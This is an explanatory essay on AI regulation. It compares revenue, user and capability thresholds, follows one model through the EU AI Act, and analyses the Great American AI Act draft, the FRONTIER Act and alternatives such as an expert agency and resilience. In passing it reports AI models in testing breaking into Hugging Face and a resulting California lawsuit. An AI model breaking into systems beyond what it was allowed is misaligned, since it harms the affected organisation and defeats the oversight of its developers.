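Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply. Accountants already calculate it, and a regulator can combine affiliates' revenue so that a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting its sales among them. But a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research may earn nothing from it. Revenue also comes after a model is built, so a fast-growing company could be dangerous a year before the rules cover it.

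User numbers show how many people a failure could reach, so they suit rules on fake images or emotional dependence. California's SB 942, a law on marking AI-generated content, applies to companies with more than 1 million monthly users, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A developer can keep its count low by selling through other companies' apps or by releasing the weights. The count is also a poor measure of AI agent activity, since one customer can run thousands of agents. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing and had no customers.

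Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what concerns lawmakers who fear a catastrophe. They are also the easiest to avoid, because a developer that doesn't look for a dangerous ability won't find one. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by such findings would discourage developers from investigating their own models, even though the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A legal duty to test would help, but lawmakers would need another trigger to decide which developers it covers.

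Most laws that use two tests require a company to meet both. The heavier duties in California and New York apply only to companies above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and SB 27 would cover only companies that reach both 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion in research spending. This spares start-ups, but a company can avoid the duties by staying under either number. If meeting one test were enough, the law would cover a laboratory that sells nothing, but also more companies that pose little danger. It makes sense to require both tests for expensive duties and only one for a short notification.

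### One model under the EU AI Act

A legal system can regulate a model based on the compute used to train it and a product built on that model based on how the product is used. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Main duties | When they apply |
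|---|---|---|---|
| Training and selling the model | Developer | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks; secure it; report serious incidents; document it for firms that build on it | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Building the hiring tool | Software firm | Assess risks, check data for bias, write documentation, design for human oversight | From December 2027 |
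| Ranking applicants | Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, keep logs, tell applicants | From December 2027 |

The developer's duties continue after the software firm builds the model into its tool. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a general-purpose model can be "integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The software firm becomes the legal provider of the hiring tool, but not of the model unless it modifies the model heavily.

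An employer could also paste applications into an ordinary chatbot instead of using the tool. That could turn the employer from a deployer into a provider, as Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out. The employer would then owe the duties in the middle row, possibly without the developer's help.

Dividing responsibility among companies can also leave problems undetected, even when all of them are trying to comply. Suppose the software firm tests its tool in March and finds no bias. In May the developer updates the model, and the tool starts to rank people with career breaks lower, most of whom are women. The firm's test did not cover the updated model, and the employer sees only the rankings. The developer has been looking for systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and has no particular reason to check how one firm's tool ranks applicants.

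Two authorities may be involved, because the Commission supervises the model and national regulators generally supervise hiring tools. A rejected applicant would probably complain to the national regulator, but the developer has the evidence about the update. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, because discrimination does not count as damage under the new Product Liability Directive.

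The EU could close much of this gap by requiring developers to warn their business customers before an update that may change results, and to keep the old version available while those customers repeat their tests. The delay to the high-risk rules creates a larger gap, because only the first row of the table applies until December 2027. Until then, the developer must assess the risk of a catastrophe, but the firm selling the hiring tool has no duty under the Act to check it for bias.

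California also has both kinds of law. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025 and SB 947 a year later, and neither law interfered with the other.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress has been considering which of these state laws should remain in force. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would create federal duties for frontier developers and, for three years, preempt (override) state laws on the development of AI models.

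The federal duties resemble California's and New York's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit it. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours for every incident, so some reports would be due later under the federal draft. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

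The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests AI models, would license the auditors. Its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. State attorneys general could receive the audit reports and help enforce the law.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the federal draft would be much stronger than the state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, while the Department of Commerce could set a minimum standard. Illinois will require audits, but developers choose and pay the auditors, who therefore have a reason to be lenient. Under the federal draft, CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor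 that was not independent. Bullock also sees a serious gap in the draft, which leaves unclear what happens if an auditor concludes that a developer's precautions are inadequate.

### What the draft would leave to the states

The draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the effects as follows.

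| State law or claim | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Replaced by a federal version |
| California AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted |
| California SB 942, on marking AI-generated content | Partly preempted |
| Laws on deploying, distributing, offering or using AI | Preserved |
| General laws on civil rights, labour, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy | Preserved |
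| Product liability and other common-law claims | Preserved |

On this account, most of the rights-based approach survives. SB 947 should stand because it regulates how employers make a decision, and the families' lawsuits against OpenAI over teenagers' suicides could continue. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach could also continue because it relies on general laws against nuisance and unfair competition. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to change how it tests models, even though the state legislature could not. SB 27's cap on research compute would almost certainly not survive, since it directly limits training and experiments.

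The draft would preserve copyright claims but remove California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Copyright owners can use these summaries to find out whether they have a claim. Trahan's office objects that the requirement applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. A size threshold would have met that objection and kept the summaries.

Lawyers disagree about how far preemption would reach. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) predicts that many state laws would be unaffected, including those on companion chatbots. Bullock is less sure, because a company might have to change how it trains its model to obey some child-safety rules. Courts interpreting other preemption laws have looked at a state law's practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling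 certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

Bullock therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules on the same subject, and a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Preemption seems more likely for duties on developers than for the notices that a landlord or employer must give. But a company that wanted to delay a state law could at least argue in court that it was preempted.

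Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Her concern has some merit because states could count training compute differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. But so far the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same. Differences between state laws are more of a problem for rules on how AI is used, most of which the draft would leave alone.

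Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block state laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* also warns that the draft does not specify what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Developers could challenge the transparency duties as compelled speech. If they won, courts would probably leave the rest of the law in force, so the states could lose their power to regulate development while the main federal duties disappeared.

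Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23 its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would preempt only new state obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). That should protect most state rules on use, but probably not a cap like SB 27's. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the change but still wanted others, as stated in the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

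### Light-touch rules

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours less regulation than either bill would impose. Its scholars generally want governments to apply existing law first, and to add rules only for specific harms that it does not cover. They point to the early internet, which grew quickly under few federal rules. This approach spares small companies the cost of complying with rules against dangers that may never appear. But, as with relying on lawsuits, some harms may be too large to correct afterwards.

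The events of June 2026 also suggest that a government with few AI laws can still restrict AI companies heavily. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. No AI statute specified what either company had to prove or how it could appeal.

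The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a formal emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. Companies that want predictable rules may prefer this to having no statute.

### An expert agency

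Ramzanali and Lenhart think Congress should go much further. They compare American technology policy to software that engineers have patched so often that each new feature is harder to add than the last. They want Congress to rebuild that policy around the new agency they propose, rather than add another patch for a few frontier developers.

They are wary of a popular alternative, an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without such laws or a federal supervisor, an AI version would write and enforce the rules for its own members. The licensed auditors in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would at least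 operate under a statute and a federal office.

An agency could also address the gap between the model and the hiring tool, because the same staff could question the developer, the software firm and the employer. But it would take years to build, and a single regulator responsible for safety, privacy and competition would be a valuable target for lobbyists. Bullock argues for starting now for the first reason, since the government cannot assemble technical staff in the middle of an emergency.

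### Institutional reform and resilience

Other researchers doubt that controlling developers should be the main defence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise two opposite tendencies. Some people expect superintelligence to transform society by itself, overriding any institution that might slow its effects. Many AI executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Others treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

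Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, instead of assuming either that AI will solve the problem or that trials must stay as they are.

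They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work no matter who has the models. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected part of AI safety. As a small example, the Obernolte-Trahan draft would fund security work on widely used open-source software and require large developers to give that software's maintainers access to AI models. If the maintainers fix a flaw, an attacker cannot exploit it in the updated software, whether the attacker's model took 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

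Resilience therefore covers dangerous models from small companies, which entity-based rules miss. It does less for an asylum seeker whose claim an official wrongly rejects based on a model's recommendation. That person needs institutional reform, such as a better appeal process. Kapoor and colleagues would support such reform in principle, but they do not work out the details for these cases.

How far resilience can replace limits on development depends largely on whether AI will soon automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are rapidly getting better at choosing experiments, but they gave the models fixed problems, so their finding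 does not contradict Kapoor and colleagues' view.

Slow-moving organisations are also a problem for resilience. If hospitals and water companies take years to adopt useful AI, they will probably take years to adopt defences against it, while criminals can use a new model without waiting for an organisation's approval. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with temporary limits on development while organisations adopt those defences.
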